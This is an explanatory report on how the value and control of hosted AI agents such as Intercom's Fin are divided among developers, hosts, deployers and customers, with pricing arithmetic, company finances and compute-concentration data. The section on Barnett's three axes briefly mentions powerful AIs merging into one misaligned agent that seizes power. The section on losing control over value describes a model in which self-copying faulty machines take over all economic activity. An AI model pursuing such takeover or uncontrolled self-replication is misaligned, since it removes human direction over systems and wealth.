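# Hosted AI Agents with Many Owners: Who Ends Up with the Value, and Whether Ownership of AI Can Stay Concentrated

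## What hosted agents are and what can be concentrated

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software, for example by buying goods, writing code or answering customers. A hosted agent runs on computers that belong to someone other than the person or firm it works for. A business typically rents such an agent by the month or by the task. Because one company supplies the computers and another gives the agent work, the resulting money may stay with the companies that build and host agents, pass to the businesses that use them or to those businesses' customers, or end up under no one's effective control.

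### The parties behind one agent

Fin is a customer-service agent. If an online shoe shop uses it and a shopper writes to ask about a late parcel, Fin consults the shop's help pages, replies, and follows the shop's written procedure for late parcels. Fin's maker was founded as Intercom in 2011 and renamed itself Fin in 2026. Its contracts still use the old name, which is also easier to tell apart from the agent's. Salesforce (2026), the business-software firm that completed its purchase of Intercom on 10 September 2026, put the customer base at more than 30,000 companies. Intercom reports on its website that Fin resolves more than two million conversations a week.

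The shop is the deployer because it sets the agent to work, directs it and takes the proceeds. People would ordinarily call it the agent's owner. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by the role each party played, treats an organisation that runs a system on other people as the deployer. The shopper is the final customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this party the recipient, who experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it.

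The developer is the company that trains the model inside the agent, and Fin's has changed repeatedly. Fin ran on OpenAI's technology until October 2024, when Intercom moved it to Anthropic's Claude, according to The Letter Two's *‘It Delivers’* (2024). In 2026 Intercom introduced its own model, Apex. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) reports that Intercom built Apex on another developer's open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), without naming the model or its developer. Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026), in force since June, still lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft for AI processing, and Sher's guide for customers' lawyers, *Intercom AI Products*, explains that a single product may use a mixture of models.

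The host is the company whose computers run the agent and which can stop it. Here two firms divide that role. Amazon Web Services hosts the data and processing, while Intercom operates the service and decides who may use it. Developers often rent their computing too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that cloud companies own the data centres and chips on which Anthropic's models run, and that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Intercom's list leaves out the chip makers, which are the layer below the data centres. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes them in its account of ChatGPT, which depends on a model, Microsoft's cloud, and processors that Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures.

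Some agents are hosted less completely than Fin. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace an unknown agent to the account behind it, assumes that the model's vendor hosts and logs the model, while the rest of the agent, including its tools, runs on the deployer's own infrastructure, where the vendor can't see it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a cloud company that also hosts the agent's code, with outside firms supplying the tools. In both cases the deployer depends on someone else's computers, but how much the host can see and interfere with varies considerably.

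### Ownership, income, control and influence

Ownership means legal title, and nobody has title to "the agent" as a whole. Salesforce, through Intercom, owns the service, except for the parts its suppliers own. The shop owns none of the service, since under Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) a subscription conveys no ownership, even where the contract uses words like "purchase" or "sale". The shop keeps its data, which under Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* includes the agent's inputs and outputs. Intercom owns the anonymised version and may use it to improve its services. It trains models for Fin on this anonymised data unless a shop opts out.

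Income is a matter of who receives the returns, and that isn't always the owner. The shop pays a fee for each conversation the agent resolves, $0.99 in Fin's well-known pricing, and keeps whatever the resolution is worth above that, such as saved staff time and perhaps a repeat order. Intercom, which owns Fin, lost money on it at first. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom set the price at $0.99 while expecting each resolution to cost $1.21, a loss of 22 cents. During that period, the shops got their conversations resolved below cost, and the companies selling Intercom its models and computing presumably collected their usual fees. Intercom's margins later recovered.

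Control of an agent includes both directing it and being able to stop it, and many more companies can stop it than direct it. The shop directs the agent. It supplies the help articles, the guidance on how Fin should behave and the procedures for what Fin should do, and Sher makes the shop responsible for testing all of this before the agent goes live. Intercom can stop the agent by suspending a shop whose account is thirty days overdue or which breaks its usage policy. It may also limit or suspend use that it believes could harm the "commercial viability" of any of its services, which gives it wide discretion. The model developers can stop the agent too, because they screen what reaches their models and enforce their own policies. Their suppliers can in turn cut them off. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allow it to suspend customers when one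 of its own vendors cuts it off, with no liability for what the customers lose.

The shop can also stop the agent by cancelling, and customers' freedom to leave limits a supplier's power over them. Kahn notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or terminate with little or no notice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no single entity controls the chain from end to end. That seems right for daily business, although it is disputed whether a host could turn its power to stop agents into a power to direct them. Control can also be separate from income inside a single firm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for its founders' company to hold 50.1% of the general vote through a share with no economic rights.

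Influence, the power to shape decisions that formally belong to someone else, extends beyond the agent itself. Intercom's product terms bind shops with workspaces in the United States to OpenAI's usage policies, so OpenAI helps decide what thousands of shops may do with an agent that it neither owns nor directs. Defaults matter at least as much as rules. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chose, maintains and may revise every feature a user meets. If a developer trained its model to be slightly more generous about refunds wherever a shop's instructions leave the point open, thousands of shops would refund a little more without anyone at those shops having decided to. There can be good reasons to leave such choices to the developer, even though they add to its influence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some safeguards, such as limits on prohibited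 content, work more reliably in the model than in each product downstream.

Fin's history shows that an agent's developer and the owner of its supplier can each change without changing who directs the agent. Shops kept directing their agents when Intercom changed developers in October 2024. When Salesforce, a larger firm, bought Intercom, it gained ownership of the supplier of more than 30,000 companies in one transaction, but the shops still instructed their agents.

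### Barnett's three axes

Talk of "concentrated AI" tends to run several of these together. The researcher Matthew Barnett made this complaint in a forum post of October 2024, after the AI researcher Richard Ngo had suggested classing possible futures by whether rapid AI progress takes place inside one organisation or across many. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separated three axes:

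- Concentration of development: how far a small number of actors produce the leading models, whether one counts compute, revenue or research breakthroughs.
- Concentration of service provision: how few companies run the models and sell access to them. Three developers could license their models to hundreds of hosts, in which case development is concentrated and provision is not.
- Concentration of control: who directs AI systems and decides what tasks they perform. At one extreme a single government commands every major system, and at the other billions of users each direct their own.

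At the time, Barnett thought that development was becoming concentrated, that there was "moderately strong evidence" of consolidation among providers, and that control seemed more diffuse. The post gives no figures and is now two years old, so its distinctions are more useful than its conclusions. Barnett was also writing about the risk that all powerful AIs might merge into one misaligned agent and seize power, not about wealth. Barnett argued that this would require concentrated control, which does not follow from concentration in development or among providers.

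None of the scheme's axes is about money, so it can't show who ends up with the wealth. Suppose three developers train every model, three cloud companies run them, and a billion people direct the resulting agents. That world is diffuse in Barnett's third sense, but the six companies could be taking nearly all of the returns or hardly any. Predictions about the number of agents have the same gap. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, in a talk covered in MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, expects AI to move from a "mainframe era" to a "PC era" in which every person, fridge and baseball team has an agent. If people rent those agents from a few hosts, control over tasks will have spread very widely without ownership spreading too.

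### Two meanings of losing control over value

The diffuse end of Barnett's control axis includes both a world where billions of users direct AI systems and one where billions of AI agents each pursue their own objective. Both would count as decentralised, and in either world someone could complain that the AI companies had lost control of the wealth their systems produce, but the complaint would mean something different in each.

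It may mean that the host cannot claim what its customers' agents earn. This is already normal in contracts. Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, assign to the customer any rights Anthropic might have in the agent's outputs. Anthropic's terms for schools include a similar clause, and OpenAI's business terms also leave ownership of content with the customer. If Fin helps the shoe shop double its sales, Intercom collects its fee per resolution and has no further claim. This is no more alarming than an electricity company having no share in a bakery's profits, since somebody identifiable still decides what happens to the money.

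The other meaning is that no human or firm effectively directs the wealth. The survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the most extreme version, a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. If some machines copy themselves faster than intended and buyers cannot reliably tell them from sound ones, the faulty machines take over in every stable outcome, until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on the model's assumption that nobody can pick out the faulty machines, but it shows that wealth could leave human direction without any company seizing it.

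Evidence for the first kind of loss is not evidence for the second. There may be millions of attentive owners even where a host has no claim on its customers' profits. A host could also have full legal title to everything its agents earned and still have no real control over it.

### Measuring concentration

Two measures are useful here. The share of the largest few is what it sounds like: add up the holdings of the biggest one, two or five owners and divide by the total. The Gini coefficient takes in everybody. One takes each pair of owners, notes the difference between their holdings, adds up these differences, and divides by the number of owners times the total holdings:

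G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n × total), with each pair counted once.

Suppose five people own a company with 100 shares, and their holdings are 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60. The differences in holdings across the ten pairs of owners add up to 250. Dividing that by 500 (5 owners × 100 shares) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.50. The table compares this with some other ways of dividing the same shares.

| Holdings of the five owners | Gini coefficient | Share of the largest | Share of the two largest |
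|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 | 0.50 | 60% | 80% |
| 0, 0, 25, 25, 50 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rows have the same Gini coefficient, but with one vote per share, an owner with 60 shares can outvote everyone else combined, while an owner with exactly 50 needs an ally. The share held by the largest few owners is therefore usually a better guide to control. The coefficient's maximum also depends on the number of owners. With five owners, as the last row shows, it cannot exceed 0.80, and its maximum approaches 1 only as the group grows.

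The coefficient also depends heavily on who is counted. Adding five people who own nothing to the five equal owners raises it from 0 to 0.50, although no share has changed hands and the largest owner still has 20%. A figure for inequality among a company's shareholders therefore cannot be compared with one for inequality among all citizens.

Anthropic, for example, gets most of its revenue from a small fraction of its customers. According to Sacra, the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 11,900 large customers accounted for 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September, and some 40 million small ones accounted for the rest. The split between these two groups alone implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.74, a higher concentration than the top-five share suggests.

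Both measures suit ownership and income, which can be counted in shares and dollars. They suit control only where there are votes or something else to count, and influence has no natural unit. For control and influence, one often has to ask how few parties would need to agree to stop the agents or change how they behave. As more businesses and people use hosted agents, under what conditions does each of the four stay concentrated: ownership of the models, machines and companies; income from the agents' work; control, meaning the power to direct and stop agents; and influence over decisions that belong to others?

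## How the value of an agent's work is divided

Income is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. Let V be what a piece of work is worth to the final customer, p the price the customer pays the deployer, f the fee the deployer pays the host, and c the host's cost of running the agent. "Host" here includes a developer that sells access to its own model on rented computers, as Anthropic does. The surplus is V − c, and it splits like this:

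V − c = (V − p) + (p − f) + (f − c)

The customer keeps V − p, the deployer keeps p − f, and the host keeps f − c. For a given amount of work, changing p or f only moves money from one party to another. However, lower prices also lead people to use agents more, which increases the total value they share.

Any of these parts can be negative. Intercom at first lost money on each conversation Fin resolved. Cursor, which sells a coding product that runs on AI models, had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. It therefore spent about $1.23 providing the product for every dollar it took in, and its users got the benefit.

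The running cost c depends on how busy the host is. According to PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the whole model from memory again for each token. Hosts process many customers' requests together so that one reading serves them all. A host that cuts its price without getting better hardware or using its hardware more fully earns a smaller margin.

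Training costs are not part of c, since they are the same however much work the model does. But c does include other companies' profits, because a host's computing bill pays for the margins of the cloud company and the chip designer as well as for electricity and silicon.

### Ten thousand support tickets

Suppose a firm answers 10,000 support tickets a month for online shops. Each answered ticket is worth $4 to a shop. The firm and its rivals have always used human staff, who cost about $3 a ticket, and competition keeps the price near $3. The firm then rents an agent that costs its host 5 cents a ticket to run. The surplus is $4 minus 5 cents, or $3.95 a ticket, which comes to $39,500 a month. These numbers are invented and ignore the firm's other costs.

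If only one host can supply a capable agent, it can charge almost everything the firm saves on staff, say $2.80 a ticket. The firm accepts because 20 cents a ticket is better than nothing. If several hosts compete, the fee might drop to 10 cents. The shops still pay $3 because the firm's rivals have staff to pay. Once the rivals have agents too, the firms undercut one another and the price the shops pay falls to perhaps 30 cents.

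| Situation | Price p | Fee f | Shops keep | Deployer keeps | Host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | $3.00 | $2.80 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $27,500 |
| Several competing hosts | $3.00 | $0.10 | $10,000 | $29,000 | $500 |
| Several hosts, and rival deployers adopt | $0.30 | $0.10 | $37,000 | $2,000 | $500 |

The last row applies only if hosts compete with each other and the firms using agents do too. If every rival adopted agents but only one host supplied them, the price could not stay below $2.80 and the host would keep taking most of the surplus. The formula also has no term for the staff, who used to receive about $30,000 a month for this work. In all three rows, that money goes to someone else.

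Actual fees are closer to the second and third rows than to the first. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. If an agent read 60,000 tokens of help pages and order history for each ticket and wrote 3,000, the fee would be 30 cents. With a running cost of 5 cents, the host would keep 83% of its fee but only 6% of the surplus, so a very profitable host can capture very little of the value.

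### Why competition could push the fee down to cost

The low fee in the example rests on an argument that goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Suppose two hosts offer identical agents, each can serve the whole market at a cost of 5 cents a ticket, and customers always choose the cheaper. If both charge $1, either can take every customer by charging 99 cents. The other then has a reason to charge 98 cents, and so on down. The cuts stop only at 5 cents, where a host that cut its price further would lose money on every ticket and a host that raised it would lose every customer. Two sellers are enough for this result, which economists call a paradox because real markets with two sellers rarely behave this way.

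Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the inference market comes unusually close to meeting Bertrand's conditions. They think the leading models are nearly interchangeable, the companies behind them have similar costs and can serve customers anywhere, prices can change freely without collusion, and customers can switch at almost no cost.

There is good evidence that customers can switch models. An application that calls a model through an API (a connection between programs) can usually switch to another by changing its settings. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a contract-review company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with a legal product. Few customers are locked in by long contracts, either. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had taken in over the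 previous three months.

It is less clear that the models are interchangeable. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, compares a popular Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million tokens written with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. Customers would not have paid twenty times as much for the same thing. Narayanan and Kapur could answer that the top models resemble one another even if cheaper ones lag, and that cheaper ones are good enough for more and more tasks. Some customers agree. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes the head of one company calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". The effect on revenue has been modest so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600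 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5% of the third quarter's total.

Capacity is the condition that most clearly fails today. A host that undercuts its rivals needs enough spare chips to serve all the customers it attracts, or it will only create a queue. Narayanan and Kapur accept that capacity may be short now but expect the shortage to pass.

A fee equal to running cost also leaves nothing for training. Hosts charging that fee would have to stop training or go bankrupt, and the survivors would face fewer competitors, which undermines the result. But Narayanan and Kapur describe a later period, when huge training runs no longer bring large improvements and companies no longer have to reinvest all they earn. They consider it highly implausible that one company will use AI to improve AI and leave the others behind.

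This part of their case seems weaker than the rest. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, which warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The leading companies may remain close competitors if they all speed up together, but if one does so a few months before the others, its models may no longer be interchangeable with theirs, and the first row of the table would then apply.

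### What happened to earlier infrastructure builders

Narayanan and Kapur also examined the history of six industries that needed enormous investment before they could sell anything: railways, electricity, telecoms and fibre, commercial aviation, cloud computing, and chip manufacturing.

In the first four, competition, regulation or interchangeable products left the builders with thin margins, and many failed. Most of the value went to the businesses that used the infrastructure. American railways brought direct and indirect returns of an estimated 15% a year on their capital up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up, and many railway companies went bankrupt. Telecoms companies laid so much fibre in the late 1990s that prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock-market value was lost. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of revenue as net profit, often too little to cover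 their cost of capital, though businesses of every kind depend on air travel.

Cloud computing and chip fabrication are exceptions among infrastructure businesses because they have kept good margins. Cloud companies made it hard for customers to leave by offering services that work only on their own systems, charging to move data out and giving discounts for committed spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an infrastructure business can keep good margins only if it becomes more like a software business or if its market becomes concentrated.

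Six industries chosen for their resemblance to AI are a small sample. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, attributes the thin margins in railways, electricity and telecoms mainly to regulation. If he is right, the precedent is weak evidence about AI companies unless governments regulate their prices too. Narayanan and Kapur reply that Bertrand's argument gives a separate reason to expect thin margins, but relying on that argument makes the history less important to their case. The two exceptions are also the industries closest to AI. They supply the model companies and have profited well from doing so.

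### Whether thin margins could repay the investment

Narayanan and Kapur argue that a thin margin on AI infrastructure would not be good business, even at enormous volume. They take an estimate that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in this infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume that investors want the money back within five years. That requires a profit of $0.8–1.6 trillion a year. At a 5% profit margin, revenue would have to be $16–32 trillion a year, and the upper figure is a quarter of world output.

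But they call the 5% a net margin, and companies calculate net profit after depreciation. A company that buys $100 of chips with a five-year life deducts $20 a year from its income to calculate net profit. If any net profit remains, customers have already paid for that year's share of the chips. Requiring the profit to cover the $100 again counts the investment twice.

With the double counting removed, thin margins still look unattractive, but now because the return on investment is low. Suppose the industry invested $4 trillion and had revenue of $2 trillion a year at a 5% net margin. Its profit would be $100 billion a year, a 2.5% annual return on the investment. Investors would recover their money but would probably have done better with government bonds.

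The 5% could instead be a margin before depreciation. The arithmetic is then correct, but the result depends heavily on the 5%. At a margin of 40%, the revenue needed falls to $2–4 trillion a year. Allowing ten years instead of five halves that figure, though ten years is reasonable only for buildings and power connections, not for chips. The calculation also omits any return to investors for waiting and for risk, which would raise the revenue needed.

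Even the more modest versions require a great deal of growth. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026. After reading the original prospectus, Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs hundreds of billions a year to recoup its compute commitments. The $16–32 trillion figure should be dropped, but Narayanan and Kapur are right that companies building on this scale can't settle for margins as thin as an airline's.

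They expect the model companies to look for better ones by selling finished products and "digital workers" that customers would find harder to replace than a model. How far this can succeed depends on what a host can do once a customer relies on its agents.

### Suppliers on one side, implementers on the other

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the surplus that model companies can't keep will go partly to the companies that supply the hardware and partly to those that put models to work. They say model companies face customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who each dominate their own layer. In the formula, competition lowers f and suppliers raise c.

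The suppliers Garicano and Saa-Requejo have in mind are TSMC, Nvidia, and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies hold the scarce capacity, and customers book it years ahead under contracts that a newcomer can't quickly match. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that the suppliers charge less than the market would bear and ration their output, apparently so that the market will grow.

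Model companies spend whatever they earn on staying ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that frontier training costs have grown about 2.4-fold every year since 2016. They offer EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, as a warning. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent the revenue from its invention on keeping its lead.

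Their case for the implementers rests on what holds AI back in practice. A tax authority that wants to use AI against fraud already has models that can find anomalies in old files. It moves slowly because it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a more capable model helps only a little with that. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion digitising hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on those records and about a quarter with patients.

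These examples show that putting a technology to work is difficult, but they don't show that those who manage it keep the proceeds. The hospital records are an odd example, since nobody seems to have gained much from them. An organisation that is good at using agents earns more only while its rivals are worse at it. In the support-ticket example, the deployer's $29,000 shrank to $2,000 when the rivals caught up. The argument about suppliers is stronger, because a rival can't easily copy a chip factory.

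Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for one exception in the model companies' favor. If models improve with use, as Google's search engine did, the company with the most customers could pull ahead. They think this might happen in coding but doubt it will in fields such as machine-tool manufacturing, where customers keep control of their data.

The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the model companies because it expects the chips and electricity needed for compute to be scarce until at least the end of 2027. While demand for good models exceeds what all the hosts together can supply, a host doesn't need to undercut its competitors and can base its fee on what the work is worth. In the example, f would rise from 10 cents towards $2.80. SemiAnalysis assumed gross margins above 70% and forecast that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

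Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, but this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was less wrong than the reported loss suggests.

The other cause of the loss matters more here. According to the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity booked for several years. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes from the original filing a figure of $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute in the second quarter. Sacra puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72. Scarcity may well have supported Anthropic's prices, but it also raised what Anthropic paid its suppliers. The fall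 in the ratio fits Garicano and Saa-Requejo's account better than the simple version of the scarcity argument, but one quarter isn't enough to decide between them, particularly as the ratio includes compute for research, which Anthropic could have chosen to spend less on.

### How much innovators have usually kept

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep of the value they create comes from the economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 with the profits companies made beyond a normal return on their capital. He concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations. They kept roughly 7% at the start, and this share fell by about a fifth each year. Nearly everything else went to consumers through lower prices.

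The figure is an average over half a century and the whole economy outside farming. It covers many small improvements that nobody could have charged for and a few that made their owners very rich, so it can't be used to predict what any one company or industry will keep. The estimate also counts only the profit left after paying wages and a normal return to investors, so the 2.2% isn't comparable with a gross margin or a share of revenue.

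A small share of the value can still be a very large sum. If AI raised world output by a tenth, the gain would be worth about $13 trillion a year at today's level, and 2.2% of that is some $280 billion a year. That income would hardly be noticeable if it were spread over millions of shareholders, but if it went to a few founders and funds, it would be one of the largest concentrations of income in the world, even though users had received almost all the value.

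Like Nordhaus's work, early estimates for AI suggest that users keep most of the value. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, writing in the Wall Street Journal in 2025, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. From this they estimated that American consumers gained $97 billion in 2024, while the main AI companies took in roughly $7 billion in revenue from the United States. By these figures, users kept over nine-tenths of the value.

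Their survey covers consumers, many of whom pay nothing, rather than businesses that deploy agents. Respondents also had to imagine giving up all such tools at once. Someone who would want $98 to do without any chatbot might want only a dollar or two to switch from one to another, and that smaller amount limits what a competing company can charge. A single host with no rivals could charge much closer to $98. The large gain to users is therefore partly a result of competition and could shrink if competition weakened.

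### What AI companies' accounts show

Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the amended prospectus cited in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It spent $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue, on compute and infrastructure. Only one of its last seven quarters was profitable.

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 financial figures public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Nvidia, by contrast, reported an operating profit of about $130 billion on revenue of about $216 billion in its financial year to January 2026, with a gross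 margin of about 71%.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$1.60 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$0.04 |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $216 billion | $130 billion | $0.60 |

The periods differ, and 2026 has been a much better year for Anthropic than 2025 was, but the pattern still looks like strong support for the view that suppliers get the money. However, Nvidia's profits show who is gaining from the construction of AI, and they may be a poor guide to who gains from its use. The railways' suppliers presumably also did well until the building stopped. Nvidia is paid when a data centre buys its chips, whether or not the agents that later run on them are worth anything. Much of the money comes from investors who are paying for capacity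 in advance of demand. OpenAI's investors, for example, covered the gap between what its customers paid and what it spent.

Anthropic's results depend heavily on how training costs are treated. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving the tokens its customers used in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. This gives a gross margin of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The same numbers imply a margin of only about 12% for the first half of 2025, while Epoch AI cites a reported 40% for 2025 as a whole. Such a rise in margins would be surprising if inference were already a commodity.

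But total compute spending for that half-year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At least $6.5 billion of that went to things other than serving customers, mainly developing new models. If a model stays useful for years, it makes sense to treat training as an investment and the 85% as the better guide to the business. If it needs replacing every few months to keep customers from leaving, training is closer to a running cost, and most of the margin disappears. The EMI comparison depends on the second view. Narayanan and Kapur expect the race to slow, which would spare the companies much of this cost but also let their competitors catch up.

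For the same nine months, Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at positive $6.6 billion but its net loss at $104 billion. Most of that loss arose because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as the company did. Comparing gross margins between companies is also unreliable, since The Information reports that some start-ups book part of their inference costs as marketing, which raises the reported margin without changing the loss.

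Accounts also don't show V, the value of the work to the final customer. A host's accounts give its revenue and, with the difficulties just described, its costs, so one can estimate f − c. A deployer's accounts might give p − f, although few companies report separately what they earn from agents. Without V, Anthropic's 85% margin would be consistent with its capturing half the surplus or a hundredth of it. Rising revenue doesn't show whether a host's share is growing, because it may come from a larger share of the same value or the same share of a larger value.

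A company's share price reflects how much investors expect it to earn later. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was offering the public 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Buyers at that price evidently expected the fee for hosted agents to stay above the cost of running them. They can be right only if there are few capable suppliers or customers find it hard to switch.

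## How many firms can supply capable agents

A company that wants to sell frontier agents has to pay for a model before it has any customers, and that cost is the same however much the model is later used. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. That counts only the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

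Suppose a developer spends $13 billion a year on research computing, roughly the rate at which Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026 on compute that didn't serve customers. If the developer keeps 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, it needs about $15 billion of revenue to pay for the research. If it keeps 40%, it needs about $33 billion, and if it keeps 10%, it needs $130 billion. Price competition lowers this margin, so each developer needs more sales and a market of a given size has room for fewer developers, unless research spending falls as Narayanan and Kapur expect.

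Following the leading AI developers costs much less than being one of them. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over twelve months, or about 3% and 4% of OpenAI's figure. A follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. It can also train on a leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets than of the leaders'. That was true of MiniMax, at 23%, but hardly of Z.ai, at 12%, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

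### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed.

Companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

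Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A sixth developer could in principle have rented some of the rest, but that may get harder. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with a fifth of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have two fifths after two and a half years and about four fifths after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, but both companies did grow faster than the industry in 2025.

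Even fewer companies make the chips. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip, in 2023, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. That share excludes other kinds of AI chip, such as Google's own designs, which by Epoch AI's figures would account for nearly a fifth of all AI compute. A large buyer can therefore do without Nvidia, but it can hardly do without TSMC, which manufactures Google's and Amazon's designs as well as Nvidia's. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI chips' share of the output of TSMC's advanced N3 process will rise from 9% in 2025 to 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Memory is another bottleneck, and now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

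### Long contracts and cloud partners

Developers secure this scarce capacity years ahead. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of spending commitments, a broader total than the $475 billion of cloud purchases mentioned earlier because it includes such things as data-centre leases. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives the details:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.
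- $213.8 billion belongs to agreements that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier's raising the money to build.
- At least $121.3 billion is for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. With some exceptions, Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity.
- Anthropic expects to pay a further $150–175 billion under contracts with no fixed value, which the total leaves out.

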